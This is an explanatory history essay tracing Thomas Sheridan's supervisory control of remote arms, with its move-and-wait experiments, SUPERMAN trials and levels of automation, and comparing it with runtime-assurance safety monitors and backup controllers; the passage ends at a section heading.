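# Sheridan's supervisory control and the origins of runtime assurance for autonomous systems

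## What a supervisor, a safety monitor and a backup controller do

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, the computer operates a machine by itself for a while, and the person watches and steps in when something needs changing. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues developed the idea from the 1960s onwards, at first for remotely operated mechanical arms. Runtime assurance is a newer engineering practice that automatically checks a controller while it is in use and replaces or alters any command that would lead to danger. Engineers have applied it to fighter aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots, and now apply it to controllers that learn from data.

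Supervisory control and runtime assurance both place something over a controller to keep it within bounds. Runtime assurance may have grown out of supervisory control or inherited the idea through another field, or its inventors may have arrived at it independently. To tell which happened, we first need some control engineering, because the two arrangements put the check in different places and for different reasons.

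### A car approaching a wall

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant, and the controller is whatever chooses the commands. When a car rolls straight towards a wall, the car is the plant and the controller can be a driver or a computer. Sensors (or the driver's eyes) measure distance and speed, the controller sets the brake and the accelerator, the car responds, and the sensors measure again. This cycle is a feedback loop. A driver who decided in advance to brake for three seconds, and did so with eyes shut, would have no feedback. On a wet road, the car would slide further than planned and nothing would correct it.

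Suppose the only safety rule is that a car must not hit a wall. The constraint set is then every combination of position and speed in which the car has not yet hit the wall. A car can be in this set and still be unable to avoid a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a car two feet from the wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car would cover the two feet in about 14 thousandths of a second, and to stop in time it would have to brake at some 167 times the acceleration of gravity.

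The safe set excludes such states and contains only those from which an available control action can keep the plant inside the constraint set from then on. A car at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so at distance d from the wall it is in the safe set as long as v² ≤ 2ad. If the brakes can slow the car at one g (32 feet per second every second, about what good tyres manage on a dry road), stopping from 100 miles per hour takes about 334 feet. A car two feet from the wall can stop in time only if it is moving at less than 8 miles per hour. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same inequality, with the maximum acceleration set to 1, for a spacecraft drifting towards an obstacle.

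A safety device has to act when the car reaches the edge of the safe set, because waiting until the car breaks a limit is always too late. At 100 miles per hour, that edge is more than the length of a football pitch from the wall.

The edge of the safe set depends on who or what does the braking. An automatic brake that uses only half the available force needs 668 feet to stop instead of 334, so it has a smaller safe set and must cut in earlier. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a safe set with respect to a particular control law, which is a rule that turns measurements into commands. They call the largest safe set that any permitted control could achieve the viability kernel. Engineers can often compute only a smaller set than that, so the device sometimes intervenes before it needs to.

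To check that a plant will stay safe "from now on" without forecasting endlessly, engineers find a condition it can hold indefinitely and check that it can get there. For a car, the condition is standing still short of the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle in clear sky, and a spacecraft can coast on an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. Current research uses much the same idea. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines a "safe control invariant set" as a set of states that break no rule, where each state has some command that leads to another state in the set. It adds that many robots can reach such a set by slowing down.

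### The two arrangements

Sheridan's arrangement has a person at the top, a computer in the middle and the plant at the bottom. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes two loops. In the lower loop, the computer reads the plant's sensors and sends it commands without the person's involvement. In the upper loop, the person gives the computer subgoals, reads its displays, and gives new subgoals when the old ones are done or have failed. Sheridan often splits the computer into one part near the person and another near the plant, because the communication channel between them may be slow or narrow. The person plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns from experience.

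*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a survey of 1940 to 1985, compares the person's role to that of a supervisor with a human subordinate. The supervisor states goals and constraints, often as rules of the form "if you sense this, do that", and the machine carries them out with its own sensors and motors. For the car, a supervisor might type "stop five feet short of the wall". The computer would measure the distance and work the brakes, while the supervisor would watch and perhaps change the five feet to ten.

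In runtime assurance, a mechanism sits between the plant and the primary controller, which normally runs the plant and which nobody has fully verified. The mechanism receives the primary controller's command and the measured state of the plant, and outputs the command that the plant will actually get. Hobbs and colleagues give this mechanism two aims in order of priority: keep the plant within its safety constraints, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the primary controller's command. In many designs, the mechanism has two parts. A safety monitor checks whether the plant is about to leave the region from which it can be kept safe. A backup controller, usually much simpler than the primary one, supplies the commands that keep it there. For the car, the backup controller may simply apply full braking.

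Some designs, of which the Simplex architecture is the best known, switch from the primary controller to the backup. Others, called safety filters, change the command only as much as safety requires. If a driver floors the accelerator when half throttle is the most that is safe, a filter passes half throttle, whereas a switch would either allow full throttle or brake hard.

The primary controller can be a person, such as the pilot of a fighter aircraft fitted with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Auto GCAS takes control to stop the aircraft from flying into terrain. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up. This reverses the roles in Sheridan's supervisory control, because a machine monitors the person who is flying.

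It matters which sense of "supervise" an author means. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a safety filter as a "supervisory map", meaning a mathematical function that takes a state and a requested command and returns a permitted command, with no person involved and no one setting a goal.

In Sheridan's supervisory control, the judge is a person who understands the purpose of the task. This operator interprets the displays and the computer's answers to questions using a mental model of the process. The operator can therefore make broad judgements, such as noticing that the goal itself was a mistake or that a diver the instructions never mentioned has swum into view. An automatic monitor uses a much narrower set of information, consisting of measurements, a mathematical model of the plant, and a list of constraints that engineers wrote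 beforehand. It will not react to the diver if the list doesn't include one. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from the model no longer holds if the real plant departs far enough from it.

An automatic monitor can react faster than a person, which matters because any delay before braking adds to the distance the car needs to stop. A person who takes one second to react at 100 miles per hour travels 147 feet in that second and needs 481 feet in all, while a device that reacts in a twentieth of a second needs about 341. A slower monitor in effect shrinks the safe set. Sheridan knew this problem well from remote manipulation, and his *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics* points out that a remote arm must sometimes react faster than its distant operator can, for instance to avoid a collision or to keep hold of an object. His answer was to give the machine at the far end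 some sensing and decision-making of its own. This protective reflex is the part of his scheme that most closely resembles runtime assurance, but it belongs to the same computer that does the work. Sheridan's 1984 diagrams contain no separate automatic component to check that computer and overrule it.

A supervisor also has broader powers than a runtime assurance mechanism. A supervisor can give the machine a new goal, reprogram it, take over by hand or abandon the job. The mechanism can only change commands, and only to enforce the constraints. The primary controller cannot override those changes, because it has no other path to the plant. The designers decide whether a person can overrule the mechanism. In Auto GCAS, the pilot can interrupt a recovery and switch the system off.

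### Why use a controller that nobody can verify

Verification here means establishing that a system meets its stated requirements. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from validation, which checks whether the system meets its users' needs. If the requirement is that the car always stops short of the wall, verification has to cover every speed, distance and road condition specified in the requirement. The car could pass verification and still fail validation if, for example, its owner needed it to drive through a gate in the wall.

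Repeatedly driving the car at the wall and watching it stop provides evidence, but such tests are rarely enough to verify a critical system. Under commercial aviation standards, for example, developers are expected to deal with any dangerous failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Developers therefore have to reason about the design itself, which works best when the design is simple.

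The controllers that perform best are often hard to verify, so an engineer who insisted on full verification would have to give them up. A neural network may steer better than any rule an engineer could write, but it is often too complex for anyone to prove rigorously what it will do in every state. No one has such a proof for human pilots either. Conventional software also becomes hard to verify once it is large enough, and each update can force the developer to repeat a costly verification process.

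With runtime assurance, if the monitor and the backup are sound and the plant starts inside the safe set, the plant stays safe whatever the primary controller commands. The safety proof then has to cover only the monitor and the backup, which must respect the constraints but don't need to control the plant well. The proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and it still holds after that controller is updated.

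Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the primary controller without replacing that confidence. They also report a disagreement about which parts need to be verified. One school wants heavy verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. The other accepts an unverified backup, provided that the system keeps simulating it forward during operation and always holds in reserve a recent trajectory that it has found to be safe. This second approach replaces a proof made once in advance with a calculation repeated many times a minute, and it depends more on the accuracy of the simulation.

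Sheridan wanted to combine human judgement with a machine's speed and its ability to work in places people could not easily reach. In supervisory control, the human supervisor is the one others trust when things go wrong, whereas in runtime assurance engineers trust the simplest component because it is the one they can check.

### How an earlier idea can be related to a later one

Two similar ideas may be linked by direct influence, distantly related or unconnected. Direct influence means that the later inventors knew the earlier work and took something from it. A citation in a list of general background shows only that an author had heard of a work, while a citation where the design is explained is much stronger evidence. A student who moved from one laboratory to another, a joint project or a shared author is also evidence. Adopted terms count too, provided that their meaning was also adopted,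 but a shared word alone is weak evidence, as "supervisory map" shows.

Even when such evidence is good, the later inventors might have found the same idea somewhere else or thought of it unaided. In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of the habit of explaining ideas by their influences, Hyrkkänen concludes that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. That seems too strict for engineering, where an author may state which design a new one extends, but it is a fair warning when the only evidence is a resemblance and a plausible date.

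One field can also influence another through a third. Suppose that designers of industrial plants took a principle from research on human operators, and that software engineers later took it from the plant designers without ever reading the original research. To establish this, a historian needs evidence of both steps and evidence that the same principle was passed on each time. If the principle taken at the second step was a different one, the evidence shows only that the fields were in contact.

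A shared source can easily be mistaken for a chain of this kind. Sheridan recalls that between 1955 and 1970 the study of people and machines borrowed its models from control, communication and decision theory. Runtime assurance also draws on control theory, so we would expect to find the terms "plant", "state" and "loop" in both literatures even if neither group had read the other's work. If each group built its own idea on that shared theory without help from the other, this counts as independent invention.

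Independent invention is common enough to consider seriously from the start. The sociologist Merton (1963) noted that observers of many kinds had been remarking on multiple discoveries for a century and a half. One of his examples, retold in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog, is the physicist Henry Cavendish, many of whose results were still unknown when he died. Other scientists later rediscovered them without access to his work. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older reference in later citations, and concluded that breakthroughs tend to be multiple discoveries. Such citation patterns are some evidence of how often independent discovery happens, but they cannot show whether any two particular groups knew of each other.

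A historian needs more than missing citations to argue that a particular later group worked independently, because authors leave out much of what they have read. Better evidence would be a record of the problem the group was trying to solve, the predecessors it named, and the steps that led from their work to its own design. Such a record may explain where one part of a design came from but not another. The backup controller, the monitor, the rule for switching between controllers and the word "supervisor" could each have a different history.

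## 1965–1969: supervising a remote arm across a signal delay

A person on Earth who operates a mechanical arm on the Moon sees each movement about 2.6 seconds after ordering it, because the order has to travel out and the picture back. Radio signals already move at the speed of light, so better equipment cannot remove the delay. Sheridan's laboratory at MIT first studied how people cope with the delay, then proposed supervisory control as a way to cope better. Industrial engineers already used that phrase in other senses.

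Engineers had designed most existing remote arms for short distances. In a nuclear laboratory, the operator moved a "master" arm on one side of a shielding wall, and a "slave" arm on the other side copied the motion and passed back any resistance it met. The operator could see and feel each result immediately.

A signal delay makes the operator stop the arm too late. If the arm moves at half an inch per second and the operator lets go when the screen shows it touching a block, it travels 1.3 inches too far, because the picture is 1.3 seconds old and the order to stop takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive. Steering back can produce the same error in the other direction. Feeling the arm's resistance through the control makes control harder still. In his later survey of teleoperation, Sheridan cites a 1966 finding by his former student William Ferrell that continuously feeding a delayed force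 back to the operator's hand makes the control loop unstable.

### Move and wait

Some of the earliest experiments used a moving target, which left the operator no time to wait for feedback. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, had people track a target that moved as a mixture of four sine waves, with a lag between their control and its effect. An operator handling a block on the lunar surface does have time to wait, because the block stays where it is.

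Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested this easier case. Their subjects had to grasp a small block with a remote hand that could move in two directions, under delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Sheridan and Ferrell found that in some circumstances they could predict how long a delayed task would take from measurements without delay. Their prediction used the undelayed time, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the number of corrective movements and the length of the delay.

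In his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, which Sheridan supervised, Ferrell (1964) found that people could still manipulate objects remotely despite a delay, which others had supposed was impossible. In a journal article with the same title, Ferrell (1965) reported that most operators found an effective strategy without being told. They made a move, then waited for the picture to catch up before making the next, a strategy he called "move-and-wait". Each move is open-loop, meaning that the operator gets no feedback until it is over. Ferrell could now predict completion times accurately for complex tasks as well as simple ones.

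If we leave out reaction time, the prediction comes down to

T = T₀ + N × d

where T₀ is the time the job takes without delay, N is the number of waits and d is the round-trip delay. Ten separate moves with a three-second round trip therefore add about thirty seconds of waiting. If the moves themselves take twenty seconds, the whole job takes fifty.

In IEEE Spectrum (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan thought the Moon's 2.6-second delay might be tolerable but called the minimum of 188 seconds for Mars "certainly excessive". That figure understates the delay, because light takes about 188 seconds to travel one way when Mars is at its closest. The round trip takes more than six minutes, so waiting for a response ten times would take over an hour.

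Nobody can shorten the signal delay, d, but an engineer can reduce the number of waits, N, by giving the arm more to do between them. If the arm can carry out five moves on a single instruction, the ten-move job needs two waits instead of ten. At three seconds per wait, it loses six seconds instead of thirty.

### What the person specifies and what the remote computer decides

Ferrell and Sheridan's article "Supervisory control of remote manipulation" begins with two options for controlling a remote arm across a signal delay. One is to build a robot that handles nearly everything by itself. The other is to put a computer of limited ability beside the arm and have a person set its subgoals, adjust its settings and make up for its poor judgement. Ferrell and Sheridan chose the second. They credited Reswick, Mergler and their students at the Case Institute of Technology with the first computer-run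 manipulator supervised by an operator, a device for helping a quadriplegic person handle objects such as tableware.

Sheridan and Ferrell also borrowed from artificial intelligence, particularly from Ernst's computer-controlled hand of 1961, which felt for blocks and stacked them. They presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1969) at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Computer scientists could therefore have encountered the idea of a human supervisor by 1969, although a conference paper doesn't show that any of them used it.

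The 1967 design already has the two loops of Sheridan's 1984 account, one closed by the remote computer and the other by the person. It also has a third loop, entirely on Earth, in which the operator tries out commands on a local computer that simulates the remote arm and immediately predicts what the arm will do.

The operator first has to divide the task into subgoals that the machine can reach alone. Ferrell and Sheridan expected this to be easy if the machine could handle large pieces of a task, and harder if the pieces were so small that people do them without thinking. Few people could describe how they close their fingers round a cup, for example. The two researchers therefore wanted the operator to type symbols for what is easy to name and move a control to show what is easier to demonstrate. In "GET (that object)", the operator types the word and supplies the part in brackets with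 a gesture. Three students developed the equipment, which included a small jointed controller that the operator wore on the shoulder. One of them was Verplank, who later set out the levels of automation with Sheridan.

Another student, Barber, wrote a programming language called MANTRAN for the same arm. Its basic instruction moves the arm in a given direction until it has gone a given distance, until its sensors reach a given state, or until either happens. The published example begins with a move forward 10 and left 500, which the operator could enter as "F 10 L 500". Either of two touch conditions also ends the move, and the program then branches according to which one the arm met. An operator who does not know exactly where an object is can therefore send a single transmission telling the arm to move until it touches something and then what to do next.

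The remote computer has to work out how to reach each subgoal. *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Whitney's thesis of January 1968, treats this as a search for the lowest-cost route through a network. Each point in the network is one arrangement of the jaws and the blocks. Each link is an elementary action, such as opening the jaws or moving one step to the right, and has a cost. If pushing a block near a hole is risky, the designer gives that link a high cost, and the computer finds a route that carries the block instead.

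To find the lowest-cost route, the computer gives the starting arrangement a cost of zero and every other arrangement a cost of infinity. It then goes through the arrangements one by one. For each arrangement, it adds each neighbour's cost to the cost of the link from that neighbour, and takes the smallest sum as the arrangement's new cost. It repeats the whole pass until no cost changes.

The person's subgoals save the computer much of this work. Suppose the jaws must move block A around a wall, with block B in the way, on a ten-by-ten grid. The jaws can be open or shut, and the jaws and each block can be in any of 100 positions, so the network has 2 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 million arrangements. If the person says "move B aside" and then "move A", the computer has to consider only one movable block at a time, so each search covers 20,000 arrangements, a hundredth as many.

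Ferrell and Sheridan thought the remote machine might only need to send back "OK" after a successful manoeuvre. A reliable machine would rarely need to send a complete picture of the scene. When something went wrong, however, the operator might need a lot of information to fix it, so they recommended reserving part of the remote computer's capacity for diagnosis.

They predicted that direct control would be fastest when the delay was short, and that as the delay grew, the fastest method would leave more decisions to the machine. They drew these predictions as a set of curves that were not based on measurements.

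### McCandlish's simulation

McCandlish (1967) used a PDP-1 computer to simulate an arm and its surroundings. His report, *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, was based on his master's thesis in Sheridan's laboratory. The screen showed a pair of fingers, a block and a stretch of ground with two holes in it. Subjects turned knobs to set the speed of the fingers, and had to pick up the block and fit it into the smaller hole. McCandlish told them to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry. The four subjects, including McCandlish himself, were all male graduate engineering students.

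In the first phase, three subjects each did ten runs in each of 18 conditions. With a light load and a continuous picture, they averaged 61 seconds without delay and 90 seconds with a 3.2-second delay. The extra 29 seconds is about nine waits, close to the ten-move case above. The subjects used about 20 commands per run, which is also consistent with about ten moves, since starting and stopping a movement counted as separate commands. They first tried to steer continuously, then settled into move-and-wait, as Ferrell had predicted. One visitor who kept trying to steer a sluggish load through the delay produced what McCandlish called "classical instability".

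McCandlish also tried showing the picture for only 0.6 seconds in every 4.3, to see whether a cheap, low-capacity video link would be enough. He concluded that this did not seem to impair performance. The number of commands stayed about the same with the light load, but the runs took between a fifth and a third longer.

A second phase used a tighter hole, a sluggish load and longer delays. Completion time rose roughly in proportion to delay, with each second of delay adding between 11 and 17 seconds for the three subjects. With a 12.8-second delay, runs took 230 to 287 seconds, compared with 72 to 91 seconds without delay.

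McCandlish then let two subjects, D.B. and K.C., use three automatic subroutines that ran at the simulated arm. One grasped the block and lifted it, one lowered it and searched for the hole, and one set it down and let go. The subroutines used simulated touch, load and speed sensors. While a subroutine ran, the program ignored the subject's direct commands, but the subject could switch the subroutine off at any time.

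| Subject and delay | Time by hand | Time with all subroutines | Commands by hand | Commands with all subroutines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.B., no delay | 90 s | 140 s | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| K.C., no delay | 91 s | 129 s | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| D.B., 12.8 s | 210 s | 207 s | 30.3 | 20.5 |
| K.C., 12.8 s | 230 s | 286 s | 24.2 | 16.4 |

At the long delay, the subroutines cut the number of commands by about a third, and both subjects found the task much easier, but neither finished much sooner. D.B. saved three seconds, while K.C. took almost a minute longer than he had under manual control, despite the practice he had gained since the manual runs. McCandlish had expected the subroutines to eliminate many of the waits, but reported that the operators kept waiting. The frequency of errors did not change significantly.

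Without a delay, direct control was clearly faster, which fits Ferrell and Sheridan's curves. The results with a 12.8-second delay do not support the promised time saving. A test with two subjects and one simple task is too small to be conclusive, and better subroutines might have done more. The benefit McCandlish did measure was a lighter load on the operator.

He also noticed two side effects. The subroutines were unreliable at first, and the subjects had assumed they now only had to press switches, although they still needed to judge distances and speeds. Operators also tended to ask for a picture while a subroutine was running, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended.

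### Collisions and dropped objects

Because of the signal delay, an operator sees an object slipping out of the arm's jaws too late to stop it. The 1967 design has no separate safety layer to overrule the remote computer in such cases, which is where we would expect to find one if the early systems had it. Ferrell and Sheridan's diagram shows one computer at the remote site, connected to the arm and its sensors, and that computer provides whatever protection there is.

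The computer avoids collisions mainly by planning. Whitney's network has no link for a movement through a wall, so the computer never chooses one. But nothing checks the plan against an independent source of information. The laboratory's real arm had no position sensors, so its computer counted the pulses it had sent to the motors to track the arm's position. The count was reliable only as long as nothing overloaded the arm.

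The arm did have one fast reaction: an operator driving it with the shoulder controller could ask for the hand to stop if it met an object. Once requested, this stop overrode the operator's command without waiting for the operator to see the contact, which is close to what a safety monitor does. However, the operator could leave it off, and it was part of the same program that moved the arm.

It also acted only on contact, which for the car in the previous section would be hundreds of feet too late. Ferrell and Sheridan could accept this because, as they noted, friction and inertia hardly matter in most ordinary manipulation. An arm that can stop almost instantly has a safe set nearly as large as its constraint set, so they had little reason to calculate the safe set's boundary.

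In his later survey, Sheridan cites "Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967" when he argues that a remote arm needs fast reactions of its own even without a signal delay. The 1967 IEEE Spectrum article does not make this argument, and it recommends direct control when the delay is short. Sheridan may have meant *Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967), a paper the two presented at a NASA-sponsored conference that year.

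A slightly later system at the Stanford Research Institute made such reactions more explicit but kept them within the controller. In *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, Hill and Bliss describe a seven-jointed arm whose operator could send instructions that paired a test with an action. For example, one instruction stops the arm and opens the jaws if a fingertip sensor closes. Without it, an operator working with a three-second delay would have to approach an object in ever smaller steps to avoid knocking it away. Hill and Bliss also imagine a subroutine that adjusts the grip to keep the arm from dropping a block.

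A test paired with an action has the same form as a monitor paired with a backup. But Hill and Bliss's operators chose the pairs to suit the job, and they also used the same instructions to unscrew a nut from a bolt. If an operator left out the line about the fingertip, the arm would run the rest of the instructions without it.

The MIT group knew about automatic monitors. McCandlish notes in his introduction that many devices already watched physical processes and made corrections or gave warnings, and that engineers preferred them to people for simple decisions because they worked quickly and did not tire. He left complex decisions to the human supervisor. Neither he nor Ferrell and Sheridan proposed using such a device to watch the remote computer.

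## 1970–1992: Sheridan's supervisory functions and levels of automation

In the 1970s Sheridan's laboratory turned from the Moon to the sea floor. An underwater vehicle without a cable has to communicate with the surface by sound, which takes about a second to travel 1,600 metres. At that depth an operator would wait about two seconds to see the effect of a command, not much less than for the Moon. A sound link also carries little data. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, estimated that even a coarse picture of 128 by 128 points would take another two seconds to transmit. A cable avoids both problems, but its weight and drag hamper a vehicle that works at great depth or has to move freely.

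The US Navy and MIT's Sea Grant programme paid for much of the research that followed. That research produced a list of the supervisor's functions, a scale of automation, and a working system for comparing supervision with direct control.

### The supervisor's five functions

The working system was SUPERMAN, an arm and computer that Thurston Brooks developed for his master's thesis under Sheridan. One of its tasks was to take a nut off a bolt, as an unmanned vehicle might have to do at an undersea wellhead.

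The operator first plans the task, deciding that the nut has to come off and then go in a box, and that the computer can do the unscrewing. The operator then teaches the computer by moving the arm's hand onto the nut, pressing a button to record the position, setting the strength of the grip, turning the hand half a turn and recording again. A further command makes the hand pull back slightly and measures the resistance. If the resistance is above a set level, the nut is still on the bolt, so the hand returns, lets go and starts another half turn. If it is below that level, the nut is free.

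The operator has to teach this only once, even though the next nut may be somewhere else and face another way. Each recorded position of the hand is a matrix that converts coordinates measured from the hand into coordinates measured from the vehicle. Let H₁ be the first recorded position, on the old nut, and Hₖ any later one. If the operator now places the hand on a new nut at position G₁, the computer finds the matching later position from

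Gₖ = G₁H₁⁻¹Hₖ

The product H₁⁻¹Hₖ gives the later position relative to the first, and G₁ applies that relative position to the new nut. A pull of ten centimetres straight back from the old nut becomes a pull of ten centimetres straight back from the new one. The person still has to find the nut, because Brooks considered automatic image processing too complicated, unreliable and expensive for that.

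While the computer works, the operator monitors it through television cameras and a screen that lists the commands. If the hand slips, the operator can intervene by pressing a stop button or by pulling on the manual control. Finally, the operator learns from the dive. If rusty threads keep causing wrong results in the resistance test, for example, the operator can choose a better threshold for the next dive.

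This list of five developed over several years. In 1979 Brooks and Sheridan wrote that a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, corrects, and trusts subordinates to do as directed. A diagram in Bosse and Heckman's 1980 Navy report, *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible*, shows the person planning, teaching, monitoring and intervening, and also deciding how to divide the work with the computer. Learning was on the list by 1984. It appears in Sheridan's report to the Navy that year and in a workshop report by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, which uses "instructing" instead of "teaching".

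### Two computers and several loops

Bosse and Heckman worked at the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, which had built a nine-foot submersible that could operate without a cable. They adopted Sheridan's division between a local computer, which mainly helps the person plan, teach and monitor, and a remote computer, which controls the vehicle for short periods and stops when it needs help. An operator could choose a ready-made track, such as a figure of eight, and the onboard processor would compare the measured heading and depth with the programmed values and correct the thrusters.

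Sheridan and Hennessy used the general names "human-interactive subsystem" for the half that interacts with the person and "task-interactive subsystem" for the half that interacts with the plant. One human-interactive computer may serve many task-interactive ones, much as one manager may direct several workers.

The person-facing computer can do much more than pass on commands. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed laying a computed prediction over the slow video or sonar picture from a submersible. In his simulations, this gave the operator good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible. At the other extreme, Sheridan and Hennessy count as a supervisor a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". The computer there is a set of relays, and the supervisor only reverses one automatic action.

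The 1984 workshop report also divides the supervisor's work into three loops, each slower than the one inside it. All three sit above the fast loop in which the task-facing computer reads its sensors and drives its motors. In the innermost supervisory loop, the person watches the automatic operation and makes small adjustments, perhaps to the grip on the nut. In the middle loop, the person interrupts when something has gone wrong or finished, and gives the computer new instructions. The outer loop runs from learning back to planning and may take days. For example, an operator who finds that a class of bolts has corroded might decide to send the vehicle down with a cutting tool next time.

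Even the person's innermost loop is too slow to catch a collision that develops in half a second, so the task-facing computer has to catch it.

### The ten levels of automation

The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their arms. The scale ranks ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer, from the person deciding alone to the computer deciding alone.

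| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the action once the person hands it over | Makes the whole decision |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Works out options and suggests one | Chooses, and need not follow the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
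| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time before acting | Can veto it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it afterwards | Receives a report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Can ask for a report |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report it | May receive a report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Has no guaranteed part |

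The person can block the computer's choice at levels 5 and 6. If the person doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. From level 7 upwards the person has no veto, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in who controls whether the person is informed afterwards.

A decision's level on the scale depends mainly on who makes it, and little on who carries it out. When SUPERMAN's operator places the manipulator's hand on a nut and presses a button, the computer makes every movement, but the decision to remove the nut is at level 1 because the operator made it alone. During the same job, the computer decides by itself whether the nut needs another half turn, and that decision is near the top of the scale. A single level for SUPERMAN as a whole would therefore mean little.

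The levels also leave out time. A veto is useful only if the person can understand the proposal and respond before the computer acts. "Plenty of time" for opening a valve may be minutes, while a car heading for a wall allows perhaps a second. The levels don't specify whether the person can stop a job halfway through either, although that is what intervention usually means in Sheridan's other writing.

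For the comparison with runtime assurance, the scale's most important omission is a third party. It includes only one person and one computer, so it cannot distinguish a computer that works alone from one supervised by a separate automatic monitor. A system's level also does not depend on whether anyone has verified its software. Auto GCAS is hard to place on the scale because it chooses and starts a recovery by itself, as at level 7, but the pilot can interrupt it, which is closer to level 6.

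### The SUPERMAN experiments

Brooks and Sheridan deliberately gave direct control its best conditions, with no signal delay and a good picture, to see whether supervision would still help. If it did, it should help more in the deep sea. They had also planned to test delays and slow pictures, but the equipment was not ready in time, so their experiments do not test the original reason for supervisory control.

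The arm was a modified Argonne E2, a master-slave manipulator with six independent movements, connected to an Interdata 70 computer. A curtain hid the arm from the subjects, who watched it on black-and-white television through one or two cameras.

Subjects did each task manually with four kinds of control: a master arm with force feedback, like those used by operators in nuclear laboratories; the same arm without the feedback; a joystick that set the speed of the hand; and separate switches for the different directions of movement. Brooks and Sheridan compared each of these with supervision, in which the subject used the same manual control to position the arm, if the task required it, and then handed over to the computer.

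The six tasks were to fetch a tool from a rack, put it back, remove a nut, sort thirteen blocks into two buckets by size, open or close a valve, and fill a bucket with a shovel. Plastic beads represented the sea bed. The full plan repeated everything five times, for a total of 1,120 runs, which Brooks and Sheridan cut to 680. The seven subjects were Brooks, with over 200 hours of practice; four people with about 20 hours each; and two beginners with three hours each. No task had more than three subjects.

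The time for a supervised task has two parts:

T = tᵢ + tₚ

where tᵢ is the time the person takes to put the arm in position and tₚ is the time the computer takes to do the rest. The first depends on the manual control, while the second is practically constant. For fetching or returning a tool, tᵢ is almost zero, because the rack is always in the same place on the vehicle and the operator only has to press a button.

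Under manual control, subjects were fastest using the master arm with force feedback, followed by the master arm without feedback, the joystick, and the switches. They did better with supervisory control than with manual control by joystick or switches. The advantage was greatest for fetching and returning tools, and beginners gained more than trained subjects.

With the force-feedback master arm, manual control was usually a little faster than supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan explain in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, that the computer spent time converting coordinates and checking its sensors and followed rather rigid paths, while people blended their movements and adapted them as they went.

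Both versions of the study conclude that supervision improved on every form of manual control except the master arm with force feedback. But in two of the individual tasks, sorting blocks and digging, subjects with the master arm were faster than the supervised system even without force feedback. Picking up a loose block hardly requires touch, so removing the feedback made little difference. With the valve, supervision was the fastest method when subjects had one camera view, but with two views it helped only those using the more awkward controls.

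The shorter paper reports that supervision produced fewer errors in every case, but the 1979 report qualifies this. In fetching a tool, the master arm's error rate was only slightly higher, and the difference was probably not statistically significant. In digging, supervised runs had no errors, but supervision showed no advantage over the master arm there either. Supervision also introduced a new kind of error when subjects sorting blocks pressed the wrong button and the computer delivered the block to the wrong bucket.

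Some of the supervised results were calculated rather than observed. For the nut and the valve, Brooks and Sheridan timed each subject's approach by hand and added the computer's constant working time. They used the number of collisions during the approach as the expected number under supervision, which assumes the computer made no errors. Brooks, who had designed the system, was the only subject for the valve and digging tasks. The findings for the joystick and the switches follow a consistent pattern and are probably sound for this equipment, but the smaller differences between supervision and the master arm are much less certain.

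Subjects working by hand complained of tiredness and boredom and needed rests between runs, whereas the experimenters had run the supervised trials back to back without noticing these problems. This is consistent with McCandlish's 1967 finding that automatic subroutines made the operator's job easier but not much faster, although neither study set out to measure fatigue.

Brooks also compared his results with a prediction by Sheridan and Verplank. They expected task time to increase with complexity under both manual and supervisory control, but more slowly under supervisory control, which would therefore be faster beyond some level of complexity. Brooks had no independent measure of complexity. When he inferred one from the manual times, the ranking of the nut and valve tasks depended on whether the subject had used the joystick or the switches. He concluded that the results neither confirmed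 nor refuted the prediction.

### From undersea arms to aircraft and power stations

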